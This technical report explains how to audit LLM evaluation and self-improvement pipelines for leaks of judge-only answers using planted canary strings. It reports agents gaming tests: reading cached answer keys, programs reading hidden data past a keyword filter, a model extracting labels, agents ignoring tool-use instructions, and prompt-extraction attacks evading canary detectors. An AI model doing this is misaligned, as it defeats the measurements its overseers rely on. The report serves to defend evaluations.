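# Canary-based leakage audits for LLM training and evaluation pipelines

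## What a canary leakage audit checks

A canary-based leakage audit tests whether the software around a large language model lets the model read information that only the grader should have, such as the correct answers. The auditor puts a unique marker string, called a canary, in each piece of that information, runs the software as usual, and then searches everything the model could read for those strings.

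Answers can leak because models and their graders now share a lot of infrastructure. A typical evaluation runs a model on a set of tasks and has a second program or model score the results. Many systems then use the scores to rewrite the model's instructions or save notes for its next attempt, and run everything again. The model and the grader end up using the same files, logs and databases, so a single extra field in a prompt can reveal the answers to the model.

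### Who may read what

The *actor* is the model or agent being evaluated. The *judge*, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the actor's work. A self-improving system also has an *optimizer*, which uses the results to change the actor, usually by rewriting its prompt (the text the actor receives before it starts). A prompt rewritten this way is an *adaptive prompt*. A *persisted log* is a saved record of a run that a later step may read. A memory may also hold *experience summaries*, which are texts distilled from past runs for use in later ones.

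*Judge-only information* is anything the judge may use but the actor must not see, such as reference answers, scoring rubrics, labels, and held-out test cases. A *sink* is any place this information must not reach.

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), on OpenAI's developer site, includes the code for a small loop of this kind. The actor summarizes a regulatory document for an injectable drug, one section at a time. Its starting prompt says little more than to produce a summary. Four graders then score each summary. The first checks for the section's chemical names, the second compares the length with a target of 100 words, the third measures similarity to the source text, and the fourth is another language model with a rubric. If three quarters of the graders pass the summary, or the average score reaches 0.85, the loop moves on to the next section. Otherwise,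 an optimizer model receives the graders' feedback, the old prompt, the section and the summary, and writes a new prompt. The actor gets up to three attempts per section and carries the latest prompt forward.

An audit of this loop should check the feedback. When a summary fails the length check, the code passes on a fixed message that the length is too far off, without the target number. When it fails with the language-model judge, the code passes on the judge's written reasoning. This free text reaches the optimizer, and then the actor's next prompt, without being filtered. The tutorial intends this, and its judge has no reference summary to leak. But if the judge were given a reference answer, its feedback could include all or part of that answer, which could then end up in the actor's instructions. The loop also saves grader results with its best prompt. The code doesn't show that record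 to the actor, but a later step that loaded the whole record would.

Other designs deliberately block this path. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) split a system for legal work into a solver, an evaluator and a learner, because they argue that a system that both drafts and grades against a rubric can eventually memorize it. The solver gets the task brief, the source documents and a description of the deliverable. The evaluator scores the finished work against a hidden rubric, outside the solver's context. The learner proposes improvements from redacted traces and aggregate signals that contain no rubric text, task identifiers, source facts or answer keys. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) also gives the models that diagnose failures and draft new prompts no tools or file access, so they read only what a coordinating agent passes to them. *Self-Authored Verification Is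 Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses the narrowest channel, a hidden audit that returns a single accept-or-reject bit.

*EvoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that improve themselves, includes a table of which party has access to what. A general version for the pipeline parts above looks like this:

| Part | May receive | Must not receive |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Task, source material, tools, current prompt | Reference answer, rubric, label, judge's rationale |
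| Judge | Task, finished work, all judge-only information | No restriction here |
| Optimizer | Current prompt, permitted feedback such as a score | Judge-only information, held-out cases |
| Logs and memory open to the actor | The actor's own steps and outputs, permitted feedback | Same as for the actor |

*Permitted feedback* is what the judge is meant to pass on, and people disagree about how much that should include. *RegHarness* (2026), on agents that write control code for robots, counts object positions, success thresholds and numbers tuned against ground truth as leakage, but exempts the final success signal. *Verify by Doing* (2026) reserves benchmark outcomes, official rubrics and expert outputs for offline scoring. A pass-or-fail result that is allowed in the first system would therefore be a leak in the second. Someone has to decide what feedback is permitted before an audit can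 check whether the software complies.

### Why a leak spoils the result

When the answer is within reach, a score measures access to it. Wahi recorded a 100% pass rate when agents found cached answer keys in their workspace, compared with 68.1% for the same agent setup on the same suite in a clean workspace.

A leak can inflate scores, but it can also hide a real effect. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) compared kinds of error message that a service might send to an AI agent after a bad request. One kind explained the problem in plain English, and another added a machine-readable fix. In an early version of the experiment the two roughly tied, which would have inverted the paper's main conclusion. The plain-English messages already contained the fix, down to brand names and exact amounts, and the script copied the experiment's success criteria into the prompt under every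 condition. With both leaks closed, the machine-readable version outperformed the plain-English version by 36.7 and 40.0 percentage points on two Anthropic models. On a third model, from OpenAI, the gap was 13.3 points and within noise.

Fixing a leak does not undo any influence it had on earlier design choices. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found that their prompt builder had been sending the agent the entire record for each question, including the claimed value and the scoring tolerance. They fixed the leak and reran all the experiments. But they had settled parts of the grading scheme while the leak was open, and they state that they cannot rule out that leaked runs influenced those choices.

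Loops make all of this worse, because each round starts from the contaminated one before it. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies robot-control agents that carry a library of skills and written memories from task to task. In one experiment, the agents were supposed to practice without knowing their instructions. An audit of the library found a memory that quoted a hidden instruction word for word, so the team could not use it. The team also found that a wrong belief saved in a library passes to later tasks, and a leaked answer presumably does too.

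The optimizer will not flag a leak, since it keeps whatever raises the score. Wahi describes a data bug that flipped some labels, which led the optimizer to delete correct tax-compliance rules from the actor's prompt so that its outputs would match them. This was a labelling error, not a leak, but the same selection rule would favour a prompt that contained the answers.

### The audit in four steps

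1. Plant a unique string in every judge-only field.
2. Run the pipeline the way it normally runs, including any rounds of self-improvement.
3. Capture every sink: the exact text sent to the actor, and every log, summary and rewritten prompt that the actor can read now or later.
4. Search the captured text for the strings.

Outside the judge's own inputs, the correct number of hits is zero.

*Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) documents an audit of this form. Its benchmark has 494 pairs of database code and written specification, and three language models look for defects in the specifications. (The study calls these models judges, but this report calls them actors because the benchmark scores them.) The models are allowed to see the code, the specification, the definition of the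 quality under test and, for one metric, a question. Everything else stays in the scoring stage. To check this, the team fills every ground-truth cell with a unique sentinel, and an automated test fails if any sentinel appears in the requests to the models, the logs of those requests or the tables of model output.

The original record identifiers revealed the labels, because a clean record's name included a clean marker and a defective record's name included its exact defect category. The team replaced the identifiers with hashes of the permitted inputs and stopped sending any identifier to the models. A sentinel in the label column would probably not have caught this leak by itself, since the identifier repeated the label's meaning and not the sentinel. The same test suite therefore also rewrites all the labels and confirms that the requests stay identical byte for byte.

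Canary audits use invented strings because such a string has no reason to appear unless it leaked. One can also search for the answers themselves, as Canedo and Chethan do with a script that lists the known fixes, adds some likely paraphrases and scans every task field that the model can see. This works when the answer is a long brand name for gluten-free flour. It works badly when the answer is "yes", or a 4 on a five-point scale, because those strings occur everywhere for reasons unrelated to leakage.

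### What a hit proves

A hit proves that text travelled from the marked field to the sink. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) applies this rule to software security. Its probes pass a canary value into a program, and if the value appears in the output or in the arguments of a sensitive call, the input reached that point. This counts even though the test harness intercepts the call and nothing dangerous runs, because the path still exists.

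A hit can show that the actor had access to information, but not that the actor used it. A marker in the actor's prompt shows that the model received the text, while a marker in a log file is weaker evidence because the actor may never have opened the file. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) grades such cases from 0 to 3. A 1 means possible access to material of unclear value, a 2 means clear access that was not enough to pass the task, and a 3 means that the agent demonstrably reached the ground truth and passed because of it. Distinguishing a 2 from a 3 requires evidence beyond the marker, such as the actor's transcript or a second run with the leak closed.

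This often makes little difference to the decision. If the actor had the answers, the score is suspect until someone reruns the test without them.

### Three uses of the word "canary"

The term "canary" comes from computer security. Wahi describes a canary token as a planted credential that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it reveals an intruder. AI researchers have borrowed the word for several different tests, and a hit means something different in each.

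This report covers pipeline audits, in which the auditor puts a canary string into stored data and searches the places that data should not reach. The test does not require a model to repeat the string, although model-written text can be one of the places searched. *CanaryBench* (2026), for example, plants strings in synthetic user conversations and counts a leak when one appears verbatim in a published summary of many conversations.

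A second use tests what a model memorized in training. The audit checks whether the model can reproduce a canary string from its training data or assigns it a suspiciously high probability. The best-known examples are the string that the BIG-bench benchmark attached to its files and the Secret Sharer method. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) applies that method by ranking each planted value against a pool of similar ones. *AgentFairBench* (2026) publishes its token in a public repository, so a model that repeats the token has probably trained on a copy.

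A model that repeats a marker may have memorized it or may have just read it in its prompt. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore advises auditors of memorization to report what information the model had access to at the time of extraction, and to distinguish copying from retrieval.

In the remaining use, the operator wants the model to read the marked text but not repeat it to users. The marked text is usually a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. If the marker appears in a reply, the model has disclosed the prompt. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) does the same with private documents that a system retrieves to help answer a question, and treats any marker in the output as a sign of extraction. In a pipeline audit, by contrast, the marker's presence in the prompt is already a failure,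 even if the model never mentions it.

Wahi also uses "canary" for a test case whose reference answer honest work would not produce, so passing it suggests cheating. Such cases are useful, but they involve no marker string, and *unpassable case* is a clearer name.

### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose an evaluation has 200 tasks and a loop that improves the actor between rounds. Each task has four judge-only fields: a reference answer, a rubric, a label and the judge's rationale. Each field gets a unique marker, for a total of 800. The auditor can plant 600 of them before the run, but the software has to add the 200 rationale markers during the run, as the judge writes each rationale.

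The audit checks four kinds of sink: the prompts the actor receives, the logs it can read, the experience summaries in its memory, and the adaptive prompts the optimizer writes. Checking each of the 800 markers against each kind of sink gives 3,200 combinations, and none should produce a match. Only the score is permitted as feedback, so a rationale that reaches the optimizer is a violation, although it would be normal in the tutorial loop from OpenAI's site.

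Each marker is unique, so if the marker from task 57's rubric appears in an adaptive prompt, the auditor immediately knows which task and field the text came from. Finding the step that let it through takes longer. Meanwhile, if the loop uses one prompt for all tasks, the next round will show that piece of rubric to the actor 200 times.

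## Listing what only the judge may see and how it escapes

Before planting any markers, an auditor has to know which information is secret and where it must not go. The audit therefore starts with a table that has a row for each piece of information the judge uses and a column for each sink. Each cell is marked *forbidden*, *permitted*, or *reduced*. *Reduced* means that only a cut-down version may pass, such as a score without the reasoning behind it.

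### Filling in the table

Auditors who start from a list of known secrets will probably miss some rows. It is safer to start with everything the judge reads or writes, add everything people used to write the reference answers, and then decide about each item. This can be a lot of material. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which tests a model that analyzes attacks on mobile networks, the model receives a block of seven metadata fields. The reference answers draw on captured network traffic, raw equipment logs, outcome labels and timing statistics. The judge also has two lists for each scenario: concepts a complete answer should mention, and specific numbers and log entries it should not. All of these items need rows, including the second list, which helps catch leaks because a model that saw only the seven fields has no legitimate way to know those details.

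Scoring code is a good place to find more judge-only files. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, most scoring scripts begin by listing every reference file they need and return a score of zero if any is missing. This check is meant to catch misconfigured runs, but an auditor can also copy its file list into the table.

Take the evaluation with 200 tasks from the previous section, and suppose that task 57 asks how much notice a tenant must give under a lease. The reference answer is "90 days". Part of the table might look like this:

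| What the judge reads or writes | Actor prompts | Logs the actor can read | Experience summaries | Adaptive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Reference answer | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Rubric | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Label | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Verdict (score and rationale) | Forbidden | Reduced: score only | Reduced: score only | Reduced: score only |

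The table includes the task description because the judge reads it too and because permitted fields can contain answers. The verdict needs a reduced form because a rationale such as "the actor wrote 60 days, but the lease requires 90" reveals the answer. The verdict's marker goes in the rationale, so a reduced cell should produce no hits, just like a forbidden one. The column for adaptive prompts should cover both what the optimizer reads and what it writes, since an optimizer that has read an answer can paraphrase it without the marker.

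By the standard in *T2J-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a log is a sink if the actor could open it, whether or not it does so in a given run. The paper publishes a two-column list for a tool that helps coding agents translate machine-learning software from one framework to another. The tool may use the instructions, the original code, the released model weights, the translation in progress, and whatever running these produces. Hidden tests, recorded reference outputs, the grading code, reference solutions and all scores are off limits. The team defines this boundary by what the tool can access because answers within reach can undermine a result even when no transcript shows anyone opening them.

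A finished table only states a policy, which the software may not follow. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents. For each, they checked whether benchmark material could reach the agent through training data, searches during the test, or the evaluation software. They treated missing evidence as "unknown" rather than "safe", so they could not rule out a leak in any of the 27 combinations of configuration and route. They confirmed leaks through the evaluation software in four configurations.

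Two authors made these judgments independently. Before discussing them, they agreed on only six of the nine ratings for the evaluation software. That is a good reason to have two people fill in the table separately.

### How much feedback to permit

Teams make different choices for the reduced cells. The translation tool in *T2J-Bench* gets no scores. In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent searches for better programs and, after each submission, receives that submission's score, the distance to a target and the best score so far. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents build other agents, and the builders see which practice problems their agents solved.

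Feedback on individual problems can reveal answers without any text leaking. If a multiple-choice question has four options, an agent that can keep resubmitting will know the answer after at most three wrong guesses. Mathematics problems with answers from 0 to 999 take longer, but a short script can work through them. Lu and colleagues count this as cheating and use an auditing model to look for repeated submissions with changing answers, which a marker search would miss. The cell should therefore specify how often feedback may pass as well as what it may contain, for example "score only, once per round".

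The wording of feedback matters too. When Canedo and Chethan compared error messages for AI agents, they had to decide how informative to make the plain-English version. A bare error code would have made their machine-readable alternative look better, while a richer message, such as "a traditional French dairy substitute is required", would have made it look worse. They settled on what a thoughtful developer might write after being told not to reveal the answer, and published the exact strings so that others can judge the choice. An auditor who permits written feedback should likewise record the exact text or template, because a description like "a short explanation" is too vague.

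Another option is to restrict what the judge sees. The judge in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* decides whether an attack on a program succeeded. It sees the public task description and a record of the program running, but not the program's source code, the tests or any reference solution. A judge like this can explain its decisions freely because it cannot quote a solution it hasn't seen. This works when the judge can decide from the evidence alone, as it usually can with a successful attack. It wouldn't work as well for a judge that has to compare the actor's answer with a reference answer such as "90 days".

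### Leaks through the prompt

Programmers often pass a whole record to a function because that is easier than picking out fields. This is how Ye and Lin leaked the answers and scoring tolerances mentioned earlier. In their benchmark, agents must find 25 values in the datasheets of electronic components, and the record for each value also gave the agent the page number, the exact source text and the strings that the grader would look for in its answer.

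A second leak was in a field the agent was supposed to see, the benchmark's free-text description of each value. Most of these descriptions revealed the number, and several also revealed the page.

A code review late in the project found both leaks. High scores would have been weak evidence of a leak, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 still found all 25 values in each of three repeats after the repair. Ye and Lin replaced the code that converted whole records with a list of allowed fields. They made both prompt builders use the same function, rewrote the descriptions, and added 12 automated tests to keep the leaks from returning. They also reworded one task because it stated an operating condition with the same numerical value as the answer.

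Besides re-running the experiments, they tried to check one of the design choices they had made while the leaks were open. A second person re-derived the grader's required strings from the datasheets, without seeing the original strings or any model's output. The two versions agreed on 21 of the 25 tasks. The instructions for this blind check also leaked an answer, because their formatting example, "1.7", was one of the strings that person was supposed to derive. An earlier draft of the instructions had given away four answers.

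Yang and colleagues ran into the same problem with text they had not written. They compared SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from public software projects, with similar bugs from the same projects that are not in the benchmark. A model received the project's name and a bug report, and had to name up to three files that the fix changed. But bug reports often mention the file. At least one correct path or filename appeared word for word in 63 of 199 benchmark reports (31.7%) and 57 of 199 comparison reports (28.6%). The rates are similar, so this seems to be a normal feature of bug reports rather than a fault of the benchmark. Both rates are lower bounds, because an exact search misses reports that describe the file without naming it.

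The team screened the reports without looking at any model's answers, so the screening did not invalidate earlier results. If either report in a pair named a correct file, they dropped the whole pair, which removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, so the results describe short bug reports. The screening also changed the mix of projects, removing 26.7% of pairs in one and 76.0% in another. Rewriting the text, as Ye and Lin did, keeps every task but changes the original wording of some, which may be worse than dropping pairs when the bug reports are real.

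### Leaks through feedback and running code

Canedo and Chethan found their leaks because the near-tie described earlier looked wrong. After they removed the fix from the plain-English messages, the gap between the two kinds of message widened less than they expected, which led them to check the task descriptions. One of these included the line "Agent should replace coconut milk with regular milk or cream". They had written such notes to remind themselves what success looked like, and had not considered that the model would read them.

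After the repair, the plain-English messages contain only the diagnosis. The script that searches for known answers reports a failure on any match, so a team can use it to block an evaluation automatically. All the headline results come from runs after both repairs. The discovery depended heavily on an unwelcome result, because the researchers would have had much less reason to look if the leaks had favored the method they were testing.

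In *AgentDiscover*, an agent writes programs that a server runs and scores. In one task, the program has to distribute work before it sees the demand, so only the judge may see the recorded future demand. The agent could not access that data from its own workspace, but its submitted programs could read it where they ran, and those that did raised one measure of performance from 0.25 to 0.44. A filter for suspicious keywords did not stop them.

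The server also returned each program's printed output to the agent as feedback. Information about the hidden demand leaked this way and ended up in later programs. In the strongest run, this raised the score to 0.201, compared with 0.153 for the best honest program.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues found these faults while adapting evaluators from earlier work. Submitted programs now receive only public inputs, with an empty folder where the private data used to be. The server no longer returns the programs' printed output or error messages. The appendix on these faults describes the repair but not a re-run of the affected search.

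The audit table needs two more columns for any pipeline that runs code written by the actor, one for the environment where the code runs and one for everything that comes back from it. These are needed because the actor can effectively read any data that its program can open.

### Ways to prevent leaks, and their limits

**Allowed-field lists.** Code can build a prompt from a record by deleting the forbidden fields or by copying only the allowed ones. Both methods give the same result until someone changes the record, for example by adding a field called "reviewer notes". Code that deletes forbidden fields will then send the notes to the actor, because nobody has put the new field on its list, while code that copies allowed fields will leave them out until someone decides otherwise. If leaving them out is a mistake, someone will probably notice that the actor is missing something it needs,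 whereas a leak that raises the scores is likely to go unnoticed.

However, an allowed-field list controls which fields the model sees, not what they contain. The curators' descriptions, the bug reports and the operating condition that matched its own answer were all in fields that the model was meant to see. The record identifiers that encoded the labels in the earlier database study were too. Someone still has to read the permitted fields or search them for answers.

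If two parts of a pipeline assemble prompts separately, fixing a leak in one can leave the other leaking. Ye and Lin therefore had both parts of their pipeline use a single function. A shared function also gives the auditor one place to capture the exact text sent to the actor, but it does not cover text that arrives by other routes, such as tool results, error messages from an outside service, or lessons stored from earlier runs.

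The judge's files can be kept in a separate container, which is an isolated environment with its own files. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, the agent works in one container while another holds all the answers, runs the submitted work and returns limited feedback. *Agents' Last Exam* keeps its reference files outside the agent's workspace, and the agent's normal interface offers no way to request them. Separation protects files much better than hiding them in a folder the agent could search. But the judge still has to accept something from the agent and usually has to send something back. In *AgentDiscover*, information leaked in both of these ways even though the evaluator was never in the agent's container.

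Lu and colleagues also wait until development ends to supply the secret key needed for scoring on the final test. An agent has 12 or 24 hours to develop its work, and during that time it can request scores only on practice problems. The key is inside a script that enters the agent's container only after that period, so the agent can't find it earlier.

Some agents tried to cheat. The auditing model flagged five runs, including one in which GPT-5.3-Codex extracted labels during ordinary development. None of the flagged runs raised its score on the final test. The auditing model may have missed others, because the team checked its verdicts against a human's on only eight trials. The two agreed on all eight.

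Withholding answers until development ends protects the final test but not the practice problems, whose answers the judge must have throughout. The loop in the 200-task example reuses the same tasks in every round, so it has no safe time to release their answers. It would need a separate set of tasks kept out of the loop until the last round is over.

### Why an instruction is not a boundary

The simplest fix is to leave the answer where it is and tell the actor to ignore it. Ye and Lin have direct evidence of how well such an instruction works. Their agents could also use a physical test apparatus that measures some of the quantities in the datasheets. The agents were supposed to extract the datasheet's value independently of the apparatus, and at first the only safeguard was an instruction in the prompt. Agents still called the apparatus tools before submitting their answer in 80% of runs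 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 92% with Qwen3.6-27B and 100% with GPT-5.1.

Ye and Lin then changed the software so that these tools appear only after the agent submits its answer, which made early calls impossible. The accuracy of Claude and GPT-5.1 stayed the same, so the early calls had probably done little harm, but the team could find this out only by enforcing the rule and rerunning the experiment.

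A model that followed its instructions perfectly would not solve the problem either. Once "90 days" is in its prompt, everything it writes depends on a context that includes those words. If it answers "90 days", nobody can tell from the answer whether it worked this out from the lease.

Sometimes an instruction has to forbid something the software still allows. The agents in *AgentDiscover* need a network connection to reach the language model that runs them. By default, *AgentDiscover* removes the agents' web tools and tells them not to look up other people's results, but the connection stays open. The audit table should mark such a cell "forbidden, by instruction only", so that readers know the result depends partly on the agent's cooperation. *T2J-Bench* also tells agents in its prompts not to look for hidden tests, but it adds that the container has none, so an agent that ignored the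 instruction would find nothing.

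## Making and planting the markers

The auditor needs a string for each piece of information that has a forbidden or reduced cell in the table. The string must be unusual enough never to appear by accident, but ordinary enough that software and models pass it on with the surrounding text. Random characters meet the first requirement almost perfectly. The second is harder to meet, and most markers that fail do so because they aren't passed on with the text.

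### How long a marker should be

Suppose the auditor searches *N* characters of text for *M* markers, each made of *L* random characters from an alphabet of *A* symbols. A given marker has a 1/*A*^*L* chance of matching at a given position. There are about *N* positions, so the expected number of accidental matches across all markers is about *M*·*N*/*A*^*L*.

The 200-task example has 800 markers. If the prompts, logs and memories add up to a billion characters, *M*·*N* is 8 × 10^11, and the result depends almost entirely on the marker's length:

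| Marker | Possible values | Expected accidental hits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hexadecimal digits | 65,536 | 12 million |
| 8 hexadecimal digits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 190 |
| 16 hexadecimal digits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 4 × 10^-8 |
| 16 symbols from an alphabet of 32 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^-13 |

Four-digit tags can also collide. About five of the 319,600 pairs among 800 markers would share a tag, and a hit on a shared tag could have come from either marker.

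The formula assumes the searched text is random, which it isn't. Ordinary prose contains few hexadecimal strings, but logs are full of them, in file hashes and request numbers. If hexadecimal strings make up only 1% of the billion characters, the four-digit tags still produce about 120,000 accidental hits. Some tags get many more accidental hits than average. For example, "2026" is a valid four-digit tag and appears in every timestamp from that year. Tags of 16 symbols from an alphabet of 32 leave a large enough margin that these effects don't matter.

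A convenient alphabet is the digits and lower-case letters except 0, 1, l and o, which people misread. Software that converts text to lower case leaves these characters unchanged, and they include no punctuation that a web address or data format would alter.

Short markers can cause false alarms, as happened in *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents remember things from earlier sessions. Its scanner, which checks runs for hidden material, flagged strings such as "arity=2" and "1-based" that also appeared in text the agents were allowed to see. Singh had to inspect the flagged records and check separately whether an agent had read a hidden file, and found no evidence that one had.

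### Where the random characters come from

The secrets in the same benchmark make much better markers. In a typical task, an early session mentions an arbitrary token, and a later session requires code that reproduces it exactly. The later prompt omits the token, so the agent has to remember it. A cryptographic random generator produces the tokens, so the agent can't work them out from the task or know them from training.

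The results suggest that this works. Agents without memory passed 21 of 180 attempts, but 18 of those passes came from two groups of tasks that turned out not to need memory. On the other tasks, they passed 3 of 162 attempts.

The test software should generate the markers in a pipeline audit too. A language model asked for a random string may produce some patterns more often than others, and another copy of the model may produce the same ones. The logs of that request would also contain a copy of the marker. A hash of the reference answer is no better, because every task with the answer "90 days" would get the same marker and anyone who guessed the answer could compute it.

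### One marker for each origin

Every marker needs an entry in a private registry that records where the auditor put it. For the lease question from the previous section, part of the registry might look like this:

| Marker | Run | Task | Field | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn | 3 | 57 | Rubric | Inside the text |
| p3vd6yjf5sbg2uea | 3 | 57 | Rubric | Notes field of the same record |
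| w8ct4nzh7rkq3xmd | 3 | 57 | Rubric | Cached copy on the judge's disk |

If each stored copy has its own marker, the auditor can narrow down the leak's route as well as identify the task and field. For example, if the third marker, the one in the judge's cache, appears in an adaptive prompt, the auditor can start with whatever reads that cache and skip the database.

Each run should get new markers. Otherwise a hit in run 7 could be a new leak or a leftover from run 3 still in the actor's memory, which need different repairs. Ten runs would take 8,000 markers, which raises the expected number of accidental hits to only 7 × 10^-12. In a pipeline that improves itself over several rounds, changing the markers each round also shows in which round a leak occurred.

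*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents reveal secrets or obey instructions hidden in documents, keeps a similar record. Each task's entry holds its identifier, the text the model reads, the marker, and labels such as which customer the secret belongs to. The software also logs separately whether the marker was still visible to the model after any defenses ran and whether the model repeated it.

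The registry belongs with the scanner, where the actor, judge and optimizer cannot read it. Scan reports should give the registry entry number instead of the marker. A report that prints the marker becomes another copy of it, which the next scan will find.

### Random strings, odd words, false facts and meanings

A marker doesn't have to be a random string. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, compared three forms while testing whether a model gives away private examples in its prompt:

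- 64 random hexadecimal digits
- 16 rare word fragments in a row, beginning "mpath migrantscter inconsistentcheon"
- a false fact, such as "The sun rises in the west"

In each trial, the researchers put the marker among the examples with probability one half, sent the model a question designed to reveal it, and guessed from the reply whether the examples had included it. A guesser with no information would be right 50% of the time.

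The hexadecimal string gave the best results overall. On a classification task, it did consistently well with two of the three question styles, except with one of those two on Llama 3.3 70B. On dialogue summarization, it was the most accurate form on all three models, as long as the question presented the marker as a new input to summarize. Choi and colleagues recommend starting with it for new datasets.

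The test measures how well a model can recognize a marker and respond to it, not how well a search program can find one. Its results also depend on the model, unlike those of a string search. With Llama 3.1 8B, the guesses were right only 50% to 53% of the time, probably because the small model couldn't follow the questions.

However, any exact string disappears when a model rewords the text. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with markers that rely on meaning rather than exact wording. They want to trace a harmful AI agent to the account that runs it. An investigator puts a signal in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the company that hosts the model searches its logs from around that time for the signal. A reference code is enough if the agent's owner doesn't interfere, but if the owner rewrites everything before it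 reaches the model, the signal has to be something that rewriting preserves, such as a caller's mood, a habit of speech or the purpose of a page.

Many callers are angry, so that property alone can't identify a marked text. The investigator therefore draws several properties at random from a list (the one for conversations has 30) and counts a match when enough of them appear together. If each of five properties occurred independently in 10% of ordinary texts, only about 0.9% of those texts would have at least three of them.

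Real properties occur naturally at different rates, so Chocron and colleagues measured those rates by having Claude label which properties were present in 500 ordinary items from each setting. They kept the properties in the middle of the range. They dropped the very common ones because these cause false alarms, and the very rare ones because an evasive owner could easily filter them out. A pipeline auditor usually has no such opponent and could keep the rare ones, which would be better markers.

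With five properties per marked item, the results were:

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Found as written | Found after rephrasing | False alarms on unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.6% |

The marked web pages and exercises were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made detection easier for those two types of text. Rewriting that deliberately targeted the listed properties cut detection in conversations to 19.2%, but there is no reason for a summarizer in an ordinary pipeline to target them.

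These markers survive paraphrase very well, but their false alarms are a serious problem for an audit. If one log entry in 1,000 contains a leak, the conversation figures imply that a scan of 1,000 entries would find that one and falsely flag about 15 others, so about 6% of the alarms would be real. Requiring more properties to match reduces false alarms but misses more leaks. On web pages, requiring all five cut the false alarm rate to 2.0% and the detection rate to 86.3%.

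A reference answer as short as "90 days" also leaves little room for a mood or a writing style. Meaning-based markers fit longer text such as rationales, where an auditor could use them to choose which entries to read. But an audit that uses them can't rely on the rule that the correct number of hits is zero.

| Form | Survives paraphrase? | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | No | Practically none if long enough | Models may leave it out |
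| Rare-word sequence | No | Very few | Spelling correction can change it |
| False fact | Probably, but an exact search will miss the new wording | Depends on how often people write it | May mislead the judge |
| Combination of meanings | Usually | 1.5% to 10.6% in the tests above | Needs trained detectors and longer text |

Random strings should be the default. Fuzzy matching, which the next section covers, recovers some strings that software has altered.

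### Where to put the marker

Text can also leak without the marker placed beside it. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools that try to detect when a user has tricked a chatbot into revealing its system prompt. Both tools put a random string in front of the system prompt as a marker and raise an alarm if it appears in a reply. Gakh and Bahsi built a chatbot on GPT-3.5-turbo and wrote 11,000 attack prompts, checking that each one made it reveal its instructions. Vigil's canary check missed all of the attacks, and Rebuff's missed at least 99% of each type, because the chatbot repeated its instructions without the marker.

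Moving the string into the middle of the system prompt barely helped. Vigil still caught nothing, and Rebuff caught only a few attacks. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model treated Vigil's string as a comment and skipped it, because the punctuation Vigil puts around the string looks like comment symbols in code. More generally, they think the models did not treat the string as part of the instructions.

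Adding a line to Rebuff's system prompt raised detection to about 72% overall, and to between 41% and 94% depending on the type of attack. The line described the string as a secret, to be included only if somebody asked for the instructions.

A pipeline auditor can't copy that repair, because telling the optimizer about the marker would change the system under test. But the auditor can still use the likely explanation, which is that a model is more likely to repeat a marker that looks like part of the content. For task 57, the rubric could read "Criterion k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn: the answer gives the notice period as 90 days". A judge that explains its verdict is then more likely to cite the criterion by that name. It may still write "the notice criterion" instead and lose the marker, a problem covered in the later section on experience summaries.

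It is best to put one marker inside the sensitive text, such as a rubric, and a different one in another field of the same record. Code that passes on the whole record, as Ye and Lin's prompt builder did, will carry both markers, while code that extracts only the rubric will carry just the inner one. If only the outer marker turns up, the rubric may not have leaked, or a model may have copied it without its marker.

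Long texts need several markers because memory systems often cut documents into passages and retrieve a few at a time. If a rubric has ten passages and only the first contains a marker, a leak of a single random passage has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. Giving each passage its own marker solves this and barely increases the risk of accidental hits.

Choi and colleagues found that a marker's position made no significant difference. In their setup, the examples go straight into the prompt, so the marker arrives regardless of its position. Chocron and colleagues found that position mattered a lot when other software processed the text before it arrived. In their hacking exercises, they put random identifiers in different parts of a web server's responses, then used a filter to remove anything that looked like tracking data. Identifiers in filenames and visible text got through more often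 than those in metadata and hidden form fields. An auditor should therefore check what the pipeline removes before deciding where to put a marker.

### What a marker can disturb

A label field that accepts only "pass" or "fail" will reject "pass k7m2xq9tr4wz8hcn", and so will a numeric score field. The marker can go in a neighboring text field instead, but then finding it shows only that the text field leaked. Detecting a leak of the label alone requires changing the label and checking whether the actor's input changes.

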